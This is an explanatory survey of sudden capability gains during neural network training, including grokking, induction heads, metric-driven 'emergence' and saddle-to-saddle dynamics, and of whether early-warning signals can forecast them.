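# Sudden capability gains during neural network training and whether they can be predicted

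## What a sudden gain in training is and what predicting it means

Neural networks mostly improve gradually during training, but individual skills sometimes improve suddenly. A network can do no better than guessing at a task for a long stretch of training, then climb nearly to its final level within a small part of the run. This is an abrupt transition, which many papers call a phase transition or phase change, by analogy with melting ice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that this matters for safety because tests on a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that change before the skill appears.

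A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A language model, for example, has a low loss when it gives high probability to the word that comes next. At each training step, an algorithm takes a batch of examples, works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss on them, and makes that change. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so that researchers can later test what the network could do at that point.

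The weights start at random values, and the examples usually arrive in random order. A number called the seed fixes both, so two runs with the same recipe and different seeds produce different networks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 can affect the result as much as drawing all the starting weights again.

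Researchers also hold some examples back from training. The network's score on the training data shows how well it has fitted the examples it trained on. Its score on the held-back test data (some papers say validation data) shows whether it has generalised, meaning that what it learned also works on new examples.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies information from those with the most weight. Heads in later layers can use the information that heads in earlier layers copied.

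Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave a well-known example in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 problems in division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The network answered those problems almost perfectly before step 1,000. It barely generalised to the other half until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to do as well there as on the training problems. Generalisation that comes long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking. Researchers have since worked out in some detail why it happens.

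The other standard case is the formation of induction heads in language models. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, if a passage has already mentioned the Dursleys, a model with induction heads will predict "leys" after "Durs". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found that in models with more than one layer, these heads form in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text. For large models, that is perhaps 1–2% of the run. In the same window, the models get much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of the input to predict what comes next without any change of weights.

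### Jumps in time, in size and in prompting

Each of those transitions happened within a single training run, but the literature on "emergent abilities" mostly compares separate, fully trained models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it. The smaller versions of GPT-3, an early family of OpenAI language models, scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, while the version with 13 billion weights did clearly better than chance. The paper's charts plot each network only at the end of its training, so they don't show whether the larger network learned arithmetic suddenly or gradually. A warning signal within one run could not have predicted the difference between two networks.

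A change in the prompt can also produce a jump, without any training. In evidence that Wei and colleagues collected, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, improved results over ordinary prompting only in models of around 100 billion weights. Because the weights don't change, the model already had most or all of the skill, and the earlier test failed to bring it out.

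Different kinds of sudden gain are easily confused. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. Their example is the addition of large numbers, at which models became sharply better once users prompted them to work step by step. That gain came from a change in prompting, so monitoring the training run would not have detected it when it occurred. The discussion below covers gains over training time. The other kinds still matter in some cases, because a researcher who tests checkpoints with a poor prompt can date a skill's arrival much too late.

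### Jumps that come from the score

Size comparisons drew an objection that applies to training time as well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many apparent leaps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a correct answer is *L* tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent of one another. A marking scheme that gives credit only for a perfect answer then yields an average score of about *p* to the power *L*. (Errors are not really independent, as the paper concedes, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.) For an answer of ten tokens the figures are:

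| Chance of getting each token right | Share of answers with all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

A moderate rise in per-token accuracy, from 0.80 to 0.95, raises the share of perfect answers from 11% to 60%. The number of wrong tokens always falls in proportion to the per-token error. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, about one answer in a thousand is perfect, so a test of 100 questions will most likely record none, and the model will seem unable to do the task at all.

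Multiple-choice scoring has a similar flaw. When a question has two options, raising a model's confidence in the right answer from 49% to 51% takes its score from zero to full marks. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that confidence and 1, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general pattern as a threshold applied to a smoothly changing quantity.

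Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. They rescored the same answers by counting how many token edits would correct each one, and the sudden gain became a smooth improvement. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing measure. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had listed there. These results compare finished models of different sizes, but the formula does not depend on size. If *p* rises gradually during a single training run, exact-match scores at successive checkpoints will show the same sudden jump.

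Quite a lot of the evidence for sudden gains remains when researchers use a smoother measure, though its quality is uneven. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that their paper does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, question the smooth measure itself, edit distance. If a model gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487, it is one token away from the right answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000. This is a fair criticism of edit distance, but it does not show that the ability appears suddenly. Their survey also counts a sudden gain in French–English translation as evidence. This case is weak because the translations were scored with BLEU, which jumps sharply in simulations that Schaeffer and colleagues ran.

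Other results that Berti and colleagues gather are harder to dismiss. Du and colleagues scored three models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights by Brier score and by the probability given to the correct option, and the jumps persisted. Gu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies into web text and saw sharp changes in the loss itself as they varied model size and the proportions of the mixture. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size, with different seeds, and found that near the critical size the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The chance of success rose only gradually with network size. So a single run can contain a real jump even though the probability of that jump changes smoothly with network size, and a forecaster watching one run still has to predict whether that run will jump.

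The evidence for jumps over training time is more direct, and both opening examples show up on measures that have no pass mark. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference between the loss at the 500th token of a text and the loss at the 50th. The gain went from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss), which means that models went from giving the correct token about 1.16 times as much probability late in a text as early on to giving it about 1.5 times as much. The change is also visible as a bump in the overall loss curve, although that curve averages over so many tokens that most skills leave no visible trace on it. In grokking, the loss on the held-back problems rises from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and only then falls, so the outputs are not steadily improving before the jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small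 Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics of a small model's text, including word length and vocabulary, shift together during training.

Even with a smooth score, how abrupt a gain looks depends on the time axis. In the division experiment, the score on held-back problems rose over most of the million steps, and the rise looks sudden mainly on a logarithmic axis. The spacing of checkpoints also matters, because a change that happens between two checkpoints looks instantaneous however long it took. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism inside the network.

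A jump that comes purely from the scoring method is easier to forecast, because the underlying quantity changes throughout and anyone who records per-token accuracy can extrapolate it. Forecasting is harder when every measure of the outputs stays flat before the jump, because any warning then has to come from inside the network.

### Explaining, detecting and forecasting

Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree on how unpredictable such leaps are, and that researchers cannot yet determine whether new prediction methods will make capabilities easier to forecast. Researchers also use "predict" for achievements of very different difficulty, which makes the disagreement harder to resolve.

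Most of the evidence consists of explanations after the fact. A researcher takes the finished network, works out which internal structure produces the skill, and defines a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly as the skill develops, while the test score is still flat. The researcher then computes that measure on earlier checkpoints and finds that it began to rise before the test score did. This shows that the earlier checkpoints contained a warning sign, but the researcher needed the finished skill to know what to measure, and chose the measure already knowing when the jump occurred. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all demonstrations of early warning are still retrospective.

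Detecting a transition as it happens requires a signal that changes at the same time as the skill. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor designed to detect the onset of broadly harmful behaviour during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. In the 24 runs where the alarm went off and the model crossed the danger level, the alarm came at the crossing in 16 runs, before it in 4 and after it in 4, so the median warning time was zero steps. Such a monitor could still be used to stop a run promptly, but it doesn't give people time to prepare.

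A forecast has to be on record before the event, and it must use only what was available at that point. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, which goes on to issue and score such forecasts on small models, gives a useful set of terms for grading them. The event itself comes first, and it needs a fixed level of performance as its criterion. Howe at one stage defined it as half of each run's own maximum and had to drop the definition when a single odd value late in one run distorted it. (That maximum is also unknown until the run is over.)

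Lead time is the number of training steps between an alarm and the transition it predicts. If an alarm goes off at step 5,000 and the skill appears at step 6,000, the lead time is 1,000 steps. A method can rank runs accurately by when a skill will appear and still give little lead time. Howe describes the result of one such experiment as "a nowcast, not a forecast". A simple threshold on the training loss ranked 30 runs almost perfectly by when the skill would appear, but the median lead time was 50 steps in runs where the skill took more than 5,000 steps to appear.

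A long lead time alone does not show that an alarm is useful, because an alarm that always sounds at step 1 would catch every transition. Researchers also need to measure the rate of false alarms, meaning alarms in runs where the skill never arrives. A run that merely stopped too early is a poor test, because the skill might have formed later and the alarm may have been correct. Researchers therefore use blocked runs, which they build so that the skill cannot form. For example, they can remove all repetition from the training text so that an induction head would have nothing to copy. Some studies count false alarms differently. The fine-tuning monitor had five false positives, all at checkpoints in runs that later crossed the danger level, and none in the 12 runs that stayed harmless to the end. By the definition used here, it raised no false alarms.

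A forecast of one exact step will nearly always be wrong, so forecasters should give a range. A 90% interval is calibrated if about nine in ten such intervals contain the true step. Split-conformal calibration builds these intervals from finished runs. The forecaster measures how far the rule missed in each run and makes the interval wide enough to have covered 90% of those misses. Fresh runs then show whether the coverage holds. It can fail when the new run differs in kind from the old ones, and a calibrated interval can still be too wide to be useful. The strictest check is to fix every number in the rule before the test runs exist and then score those runs once, as Howe did.

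## Theory of sudden learning and its warning signs

When a skill stays at chance level for thousands of steps and then appears, it may have been forming all along in weights whose growth barely changed the loss. Or a random fluctuation in training may have produced it. Gradual growth can be measured before the skill appears, but a random fluctuation mostly leaves nothing to measure beforehand. Researchers have studied both in models simple enough to solve exactly, the simplest of which has only two weights.

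### A product of two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its two weights, *a* and *b*, and outputs the product *p*. The right answer is always 1, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(1 − *p*)². Both weights start at 0.01, so the output starts at 0.0001.

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training in which the steps are infinitely small, so that the weights move continuously. Each weight moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope of the loss. For *a* that speed is (1 − *p*)*b*, and for *b* it is (1 − *p*)*a*. Each weight's speed is therefore proportional to the size of the other, and while both are tiny neither gets far. They start equal and stay equal, and the product rule gives

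d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

*p* grows exponentially while it is small and levels off as it nears 1. The exact solution is *p*/(1 − *p*) = exp(2*t*)/9,999, so *p* reaches one half at about *t* = 4.6.

| Time | Output *p* | Loss, as a share of its starting value | Natural logarithm of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100% | −9.2 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 99.9% | −7.2 |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 98.9% | −5.2 |
| 2.3 | 0.0099 | 98.1% | −4.6 |
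| 3 | 0.039 | 92.4% | −3.2 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 59.4% | −1.5 |
| 4.6 | 0.50 | 25.3% | −0.7 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.3% | −0.1 |

At time 2.3, halfway to the jump, the loss has fallen by only 2%, but the logarithm of *p* has risen almost linearly, by 2 per unit of time. Someone who measured *p* at times 1 and 2 and extended the line through its logarithm until *p* reached 1 would correctly forecast the jump at time 4.6.

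That forecaster has to know both the final value of *p* and that *p* is the quantity to follow. In this tiny network the output is *p* itself, so a precise enough score would reveal the growth. A large network's output adds up contributions from millions of weights, and a contribution of 0.0007 would be too small to notice among the rest.

The wait depends only weakly on the starting weights. Halving both to 0.005 raises the half-way time from 4.6 to 5.3, and each further halving adds another 0.7.

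### A product of three weights

Adding a third weight changes the behaviour a good deal. If all three weights have the same value *u*, the output is *u*³. Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the product of the other two, which gives d*u*/d*t* = *u*²(1 − *u*³). Until late in the run, 1 − *u*³ is almost exactly 1, so d*u*/d*t* is about *u*², and the solution starting from *u* = 0.01 is 1/*u* = 100 − *t*.

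The wait is therefore about 100 time units (the exact half-way time is 99.2). The weights spend half of it moving from 0.01 to 0.02 and another quarter moving from 0.02 to 0.04. After the wait, the output climbs from 10% to 90% of its target in about two time units. The climb takes roughly as long as it does with two weights, but the wait is more than twenty times as long, so the jump looks far more sudden on a plot of the whole run.

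Halving the starting weight doubles the wait before the jump, to about 200. Ordinary variation between seeds would also change the timing a lot, since the jump comes near time 125 with a starting weight of 0.008 and near time 83 with 0.012.

The loss is also a much worse guide, because it doesn't fall by its first 2% until about time 95, less than four time units before the jump. A forecaster who knew the shape of the growth would get plenty of warning from the weights, because 1/*u* falls in a straight line that reaches zero at time 100. But a forecaster who expected exponential growth, and had watched the weights double in the first 50 units, would expect each further doubling to take 50 units and predict the jump at about time 330, more than three times the actual time.

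### Sparse parities

In both examples, the right weights are already in place at the start, and training only makes them grow. Most real learning also involves finding out which inputs matter. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies this search in isolation, using the sparse parity problem.

Each input is a string of *n* random bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is the product of *k* of them, always at the same positions, which the network is not given. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, the network has to find one set of three positions among 19,600. In principle, about 15 labelled examples contain nearly enough information to identify the set, because each example rules out about half of the remaining sets. The computation is harder, because any method that learns only from noisy averages over examples, as gradient training does, needs on the order of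 *n* to the power *k* of those averages.

A guess scores above chance only if it uses exactly the right set of bits. Suppose the label is the product of bits 3, 17 and 41, and a learner has found 3 and 17. The product of those two differs from the label by a factor of bit 41, which is +1 half of the time and −1 the other half, so the guess is right half of the time. Guessing the product of bits 3, 17 and 22 does no better, because the leftover factor is the product of bits 22 and 41, which is also equally likely to be +1 or −1.

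Neural networks nevertheless learn the task. Barak and colleagues tried 15 network designs, most of them with two layers or fewer, on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four relevant positions. For every combination of design, batch size, loss and type of starting weights, at least one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, led to success in at least 20% of 25 trials. Successful runs took no more than 100,000 steps. A small transformer also learned, though less reliably and only with batches of at least 16 examples. In almost all designs the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped fast. The exceptions were two wide networks that used a polynomial in place of the usual activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's summed input into its output. Their error fell steadily from the start, so the task does not always produce a plateau.

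Training can make progress even when a partial solution doesn't raise the score, because the gradient carries more information than the score does. At the start a neuron responds to something crude, for instance whether most of its inputs are +1. This response correlates faintly with products of *k* − 1 bits, which determine the slope for the weight on a relevant bit, and more faintly with products of *k* + 1 bits, which determine the slope for an irrelevant one. Relevant weights therefore get a slightly stronger push. With a batch of around *n* to the power *k* − 1 examples, the first gradient is enough to identify the hidden set. In smaller batches noise hides the difference at any one step, but the difference adds up over many steps. Barak and colleagues proved that two-layer networks learn the task this way, though the proof requires very large batches, an even *k* and particular starting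 weights. Networks in their experiments learned it even with one example per batch.

They could follow the whole course of training for an idealised design. The network splits the input into *k* equal blocks, each with one relevant bit, takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums together. Under gradient flow, the weights on irrelevant bits never change. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. This is the equation from the small examples above without the factor that slows growth near the target.

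The error stays near 50% because the irrelevant weights keep their random starting values and obscure the relevant bit. The relevant weight has to grow to roughly the square root of the block length before its bit outweighs the others. Multiplying the blocks also keeps the error near 50%, because if each of three sums has the right sign 60% of the time, their product has the right sign only 50.4% of the time. The network's error drops below 49% only when each sum has the right sign almost 64% of the time.

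Their theorem applies when *k* is at least 3 and the relevant weights start with a positive product, which happens half of the time. Gradient flow then spends nearly all of its time before convergence with an error of at least 49%. The fraction of that time spent below 49% error shrinks as the blocks get longer, in proportion to one over the square root of the block length when *k* is 3 and to one over the block length when *k* is 4. Although the process is deterministic once training starts, the jump still looks like a sudden discovery.

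### Steady progress or random search

Barak and colleagues tested in several ways whether a network finds the hidden set by random search, as the noise in real training might suggest. A random search has the same small chance of success at every step, so the first step is the single most likely moment for it to succeed, and some runs should succeed early. In a million trials, some took far longer than the typical run, but none succeeded anywhere near the start.

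Runs that started from identical weights but trained on different random examples learned at similar times, while runs with different starting weights learned at widely different times. The timing therefore depended mostly on the starting weights rather than the order of the data. If neurons were searching independently, a network with ten times as many should learn about ten times faster. But on a task with 40 bits and three relevant positions, the learning time stopped improving once the network was fairly wide.

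Barak and colleagues then looked inside the networks for quantities that changed during the plateau. The simplest was the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. It rose gradually while loss and accuracy were still flat, and it behaved differently when they trained the network on pure noise. Computing it requires a saved copy of the starting weights but no knowledge of the hidden set, so it is more useful for forecasting than a measure designed after studying the finished network. The result was exploratory, though. They used the measure to show that progress was under way, but they did not set a warning threshold and test it on new runs.

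The dependence on starting weights could help forecasters, because a developer has those weights before training begins, but it may not carry over to other networks. If timing is as sensitive to a tiny change in a weight as the finding Havlík cites suggests, knowing the starting weights would help very little without running the training.

### From one plateau to the next

In the two-weight example, the point where both weights are zero is a saddle point of the loss. The slope there is zero, as it is at the bottom of a valley, but the loss falls if both weights rise together and increases if one rises while the other falls. A network that starts near a saddle leaves it slowly, and a network with several things to learn may pass near several saddles, a pattern usually called *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the network as growing more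 complex with each saddle it leaves, while the loss alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops.

With a second pair of weights, the loss falls in two separate drops. The first product has a target of 1, as before, and the second has a target of 0.5. The second product follows d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*(0.5 − *p*), and from the same start of 0.0001 it reaches half of its target at time 8.5. The total loss drops steeply around time 4.6, flattens out at a little over 0.1, and drops again around time 8.5. The weaker pattern takes almost twice as long to learn because its growth rate is half as large.

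*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) contains a theorem of this kind for networks with no activation function. Each pattern's strength is a singular value of a matrix and measures how much the pattern contributes. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, a pattern's waiting time becomes inversely proportional to its strength. Each wait grows with the logarithm of one over the starting size, but the move to the next saddle takes roughly the same time however small the starting weights are. In such a network, one could compute the times of all the jumps from the data before training.

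*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) extends parts of this to more realistic networks. It derives how long the first plateau lasts when *r* layers start with small weights of size ε and the others start at normal size. With one small layer there is no extra wait. With two, the wait grows as log(1/ε), and with three or more it grows as (1/ε)ʳ⁻², which matches the two- and three-weight examples. For ε = 0.01, going from three small layers to four makes the wait about 100 times longer. Adding layers of normal size changes only the constants.

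That result is of limited use for prediction for two reasons. First, a network with a single output learns several features of the target together as it leaves the first saddle, in proportions fixed in advance by the data, so features do not always produce separate jumps. Second, the theorem requires the target to correlate with individual inputs. In a sparse parity problem with *k* of 2 or more, the label does not correlate with any single bit, so the formula does not cover the task that shows hidden progress most clearly.

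*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, 2025) covers two-layer networks with small starting weights. During a plateau in the loss, the dormant neurons slowly turn towards useful directions, and then one of them grows quickly and the loss drops. The method approximates training as an alternation between these two stages, and the predicted order, timing and size of the drops match experiments. For a network learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap around, it predicts that the network learns the component waves of the solution one at a time, strongest first.

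The same mathematics applies to a simplified transformer. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, E and colleagues (2024) gave a two-layer model a task that combined copying the token two places before the current one with a part that needed an induction head. The model learned the fixed copying almost at once, then sat on a plateau before it learned induction. Fixed copying came first because it depends on a single weight, which moves at full speed from the start. The induction head compares tokens through a product of two weights (attention multiplies a "query" by a "key"), so it grows exponentially from a tiny start, as in the two-weight example. The plateau lengthens with the logarithm of one over the starting weight, and in direct proportion to the length of the input.

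During the plateau, the weight behind the induction head grows exponentially while the loss hardly moves, so the forecast from the two-weight example would work here too. However, the theorem relies on strong simplifications. The inputs are random numbers instead of words, and Wang and colleagues trained the first layer to completion before starting on the second, so their analysis doesn't show how the two halves of an induction circuit form when they train together. The theorem also gives the same order of magnitude for the time the induction loss takes to fall by 1% and by 99%, so only the simulations show that the drop is short compared with the plateau.

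The theory is still incomplete for ordinary deep networks. Researchers have observed successive plateaus in deep networks with ReLU activations (which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones to zero), both with and without labelled data. However, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) reports that earlier proofs for deep nonlinear networks all relied on the network behaving like a linear one. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* lists the complete course of training in deeper networks as an open problem. Besides saddles, another candidate explanation is a Bayesian account that describes transitions as moves between regions of the loss landscape.

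### Tipping points and lucky kicks

Ecologists and climate scientists were looking for warnings of sudden change long before large language models existed, and they distinguish two mechanisms. The changing system can be pictured as a ball in a bowl, kept moving by small random nudges. In the first mechanism, some outside condition slowly makes the bowl shallower until it vanishes and the ball rolls away. The moment the bowl vanishes is called a tipping point, or bifurcation.

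As the bowl gets shallower, the ball takes longer to return to the centre after each nudge. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain how this effect, called critical slowing down, produces measurable warnings. If α is the fraction of a displacement that remains at the next measurement, slower recovery brings α closer to 1, and successive measurements resemble each other more closely (their autocorrelation rises). The variance also rises, because the effects of earlier nudges remain when new ones arrive. It equals the variance of a single nudge divided by 1 − α², which is about 1.3 times the single-nudge variance when α is 0.5, 5 times when α is 0.9, and 50 times when α is 0.99. In their model of a harvested population, the correlation between successive values rose from 0.76 to 0.90 as the population neared collapse, and the standard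 deviation rose from 0.016 to 0.091.

In the second mechanism, the bowl keeps its shape and an unusually strong run of nudges pushes the ball over the rim. Nothing changes beforehand, so there is no warning sign to detect. The waiting time is also memoryless, meaning that a jump does not become more likely the longer the system has waited. If the chance of a jump is one in a thousand at each step, the chance of a jump within the next 100 steps is about 9.5%, whether the system has already waited 5,000 steps or none.

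Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, applied this distinction to the abrupt climate shifts of the last ice age, which are recorded in a Greenland ice core. Autocorrelation and variance both rise before a bifurcation, and they argued that a rise in only one is not a warning. Neither rose significantly before the ice-age shifts, and the waiting times between shifts fitted the memoryless pattern. Ditlevsen and Johnsen concluded that noise had triggered the shifts and that early detection of future ones "might be wishful thinking".

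A neural network can get stuck in a partly trained state until training noise frees it. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) showed this in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* by deliberately trapping a small network. It had 170 weights, no activation function and two patterns to learn, and a penalty on large weights created a barrier between having learned one pattern and having learned both. From random starting weights, the network learned both patterns in about 10 passes through the data. When Ersoy and Wiesner placed it in the one-pattern state, it stayed there for about 5,500 passes and then abruptly learned the second.

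Noise in training grows with the learning rate and shrinks as batches get larger. In Ersoy and Wiesner's experiments, the logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with batch size divided by learning rate. Doubling the batch size therefore squares the factor by which the barrier prolongs the wait, turning a tenfold delay into a hundredfold one. A developer could use this relationship to shorten the average wait, but not to predict when a particular run will escape. Ersoy and Wiesner propose the mechanism as an explanation of grokking, which others attribute to competition between memorising and generalising. Their control run weakens the case, because it started from random weights, as ordinary training does, and never fell into the trap.

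The standard warning signs are unreliable even when a real tipping point is approaching. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions. *Echoes Before Collapse* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) compared simulated systems nearing a tipping point with systems in which only the noise had temporarily increased. In most of the six systems tested, variance did no better than chance at telling the two apart. Changing the learning rate while training a neural network also changes the amount of noise, so it would shift the variance even if no transition were approaching.

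The same researchers trained a classifier to recognise flickering, in which a system switches back and forth between two states before settling in the new one. It did much better than variance on the simulated systems, but it missed the flickering in two of five real records, and not every system flickers before a transition. In a training run, flickering would look like a skill that is present at one checkpoint and gone at the next.

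The loss can drop abruptly without a tipping point, or bifurcation. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) describes a simple model of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In this model, the loss falls suddenly around the 1,500th pass through the data, although the network never undergoes a bifurcation during learning.

### What kind of jump the parity task shows

The parity results fit the explanation based on small products of weights, which grow from the first training step and whose starting values largely determine when the sudden gain occurs. If the gain came from noise, through a memoryless process, some of the million trials would have succeeded early and the timing would have depended on the random examples, but neither happened.

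Critical slowing down occurs when a stable state gradually loses its stability. It does not describe a network near a saddle, which is in an unstable state from the start but moves away too slowly for the change to show in the loss. The warning sign to look for is therefore sustained growth in particular weights or internal patterns, rather than a rise in the variance of the loss.

Detecting the instability is easier than predicting when a sudden gain will occur. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) derived a threshold at which a network's internal representation can first separate into distinct clusters, and tracked it in small transformers learning arithmetic. The networks had crossed the threshold by step 100, but accuracy on held-back problems did not rise until about 8,400 steps later. Across six settings of weight decay (a rule that shrinks all weights slightly at each step), each doubling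 of the decay cut this delay by a little more than half. Accuracy did not jump in any of the three runs without weight decay. To predict the timing, a forecaster would also need to know how fast the unstable pattern is growing and whether that growth is exponential, as with two weights, or starts more slowly and accelerates, as with three.

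## Experiments on grokking

The small networks in which Power and colleagues discovered grokking train on a single graphics processor, so researchers can change one part of the training setup, repeat the run with several random seeds, and see whether and when the transition still happens. They have also worked out how the trained networks do the arithmetic.

### Less data, longer wait

Power and colleagues represented each task as a table. For division modulo 97, each row and each column stands for a number, and each cell contains the result of dividing one by the other. The network trains on some of the cells and has to fill in the rest. Every number appears as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't reveal that 5 comes after 4, or even that the symbols are numbers.

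The division run that took close to a million steps to generalise was an extreme case. Power and colleagues trained it without weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin. In most of their experiments, they used a weight decay of 1 and stopped after 100,000 steps. They compared changes to the training recipe on another task, combining permutations of five objects. Weight decay helped most, and with it the network needed less than half as much data as with most of the alternatives.

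The share of the table in the training set strongly affects when a network generalises. On the permutation task, networks fitted their training examples within 1,000 to 10,000 steps whatever the share, but the time they took to generalise varied far more. When the share was between 25% and 30%, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%, which compounds to a five- to eightfold increase over five points. With much larger shares, scores on the training cells and held-out cells rose together. On one polynomial, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network never generalised within the step limit, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

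A researcher can use curves like these to tell which of two training recipes will probably take longer, but the curves don't show what happens inside a network in the meantime.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Given an input such as "50 70 =", the network had to output the remainder when the sum is divided by 113, which here is 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800 examples, with a weight decay of 1. Each step used every training example, so one step was one epoch. The network soon answered all of its training examples correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

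The trained network adds numbers modulo 113 by adding angles, as if the numbers were positions on a clock face with 113 marks. The number 50 is 159.3° clockwise from the top and 70 is 223.0°. These add up to 382.3°, which is a full turn plus 22.3°, the position of 7. A full turn returns to the same position, so the sum wraps round at 113.

The network stores each number's position as a cosine and a sine. To add two angles *A* and *B*, it uses a rule from school trigonometry:

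cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*.

For 50 and 70, the cosine of the combined angle is (−0.935 × −0.731) − (0.354 × −0.682) = 0.925, which corresponds to 22.3°. A similar rule gives the sine. The attention heads and the layer of neurons after them do the multiplications. The last step gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, which is higher the closer that answer's position is to the combined angle.

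On a single clock, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, since 6 and 8 are only 3.2° away from 7. The network solves this by using several clocks that run at different speeds. The main run had five, where adding 1 to a number moves it 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions instead of one. Nanda and colleagues call these five numbers the key frequencies. The table gives the cosine on each clock for three possible answers to 50 + 70, and the total with all clocks weighted equally (the real network's weights differ somewhat).

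| Possible answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The numbers 15 and 7 are at nearly the same position on the clock with speed 14, but they are almost opposite each other on the clock with speed 35. Only the correct answer scores highly on all five clocks.

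Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening on the network. Any pattern of scores over the pairs can be broken down into waves of different frequencies. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly. Deleting everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly worsening the network's performance.

### Two measures of hidden progress

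Knowing the algorithm, they could go back to earlier checkpoints and ask how much of it was already there. They defined two progress measures:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting every wave from the scores except those at the key frequencies. If it is low, the rotation algorithm can do the task by itself.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. If it is low, the network can answer those examples from memory. If it is high, the network has come to depend on rotation even for examples it once memorised.

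Training fell into three phases.

| Epochs | Phase | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on held-back pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one computation. The rotation circuit formed over about 8,000 epochs, during which neither the training loss nor the test loss moved. The sudden gain came only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything but the key frequencies from a checkpoint partway through training, its accuracy improved, so the network had found a general method before it removed the memorised answers that were interfering with it. This is the clearest known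 case of a skill growing steadily while the test score stays flat.

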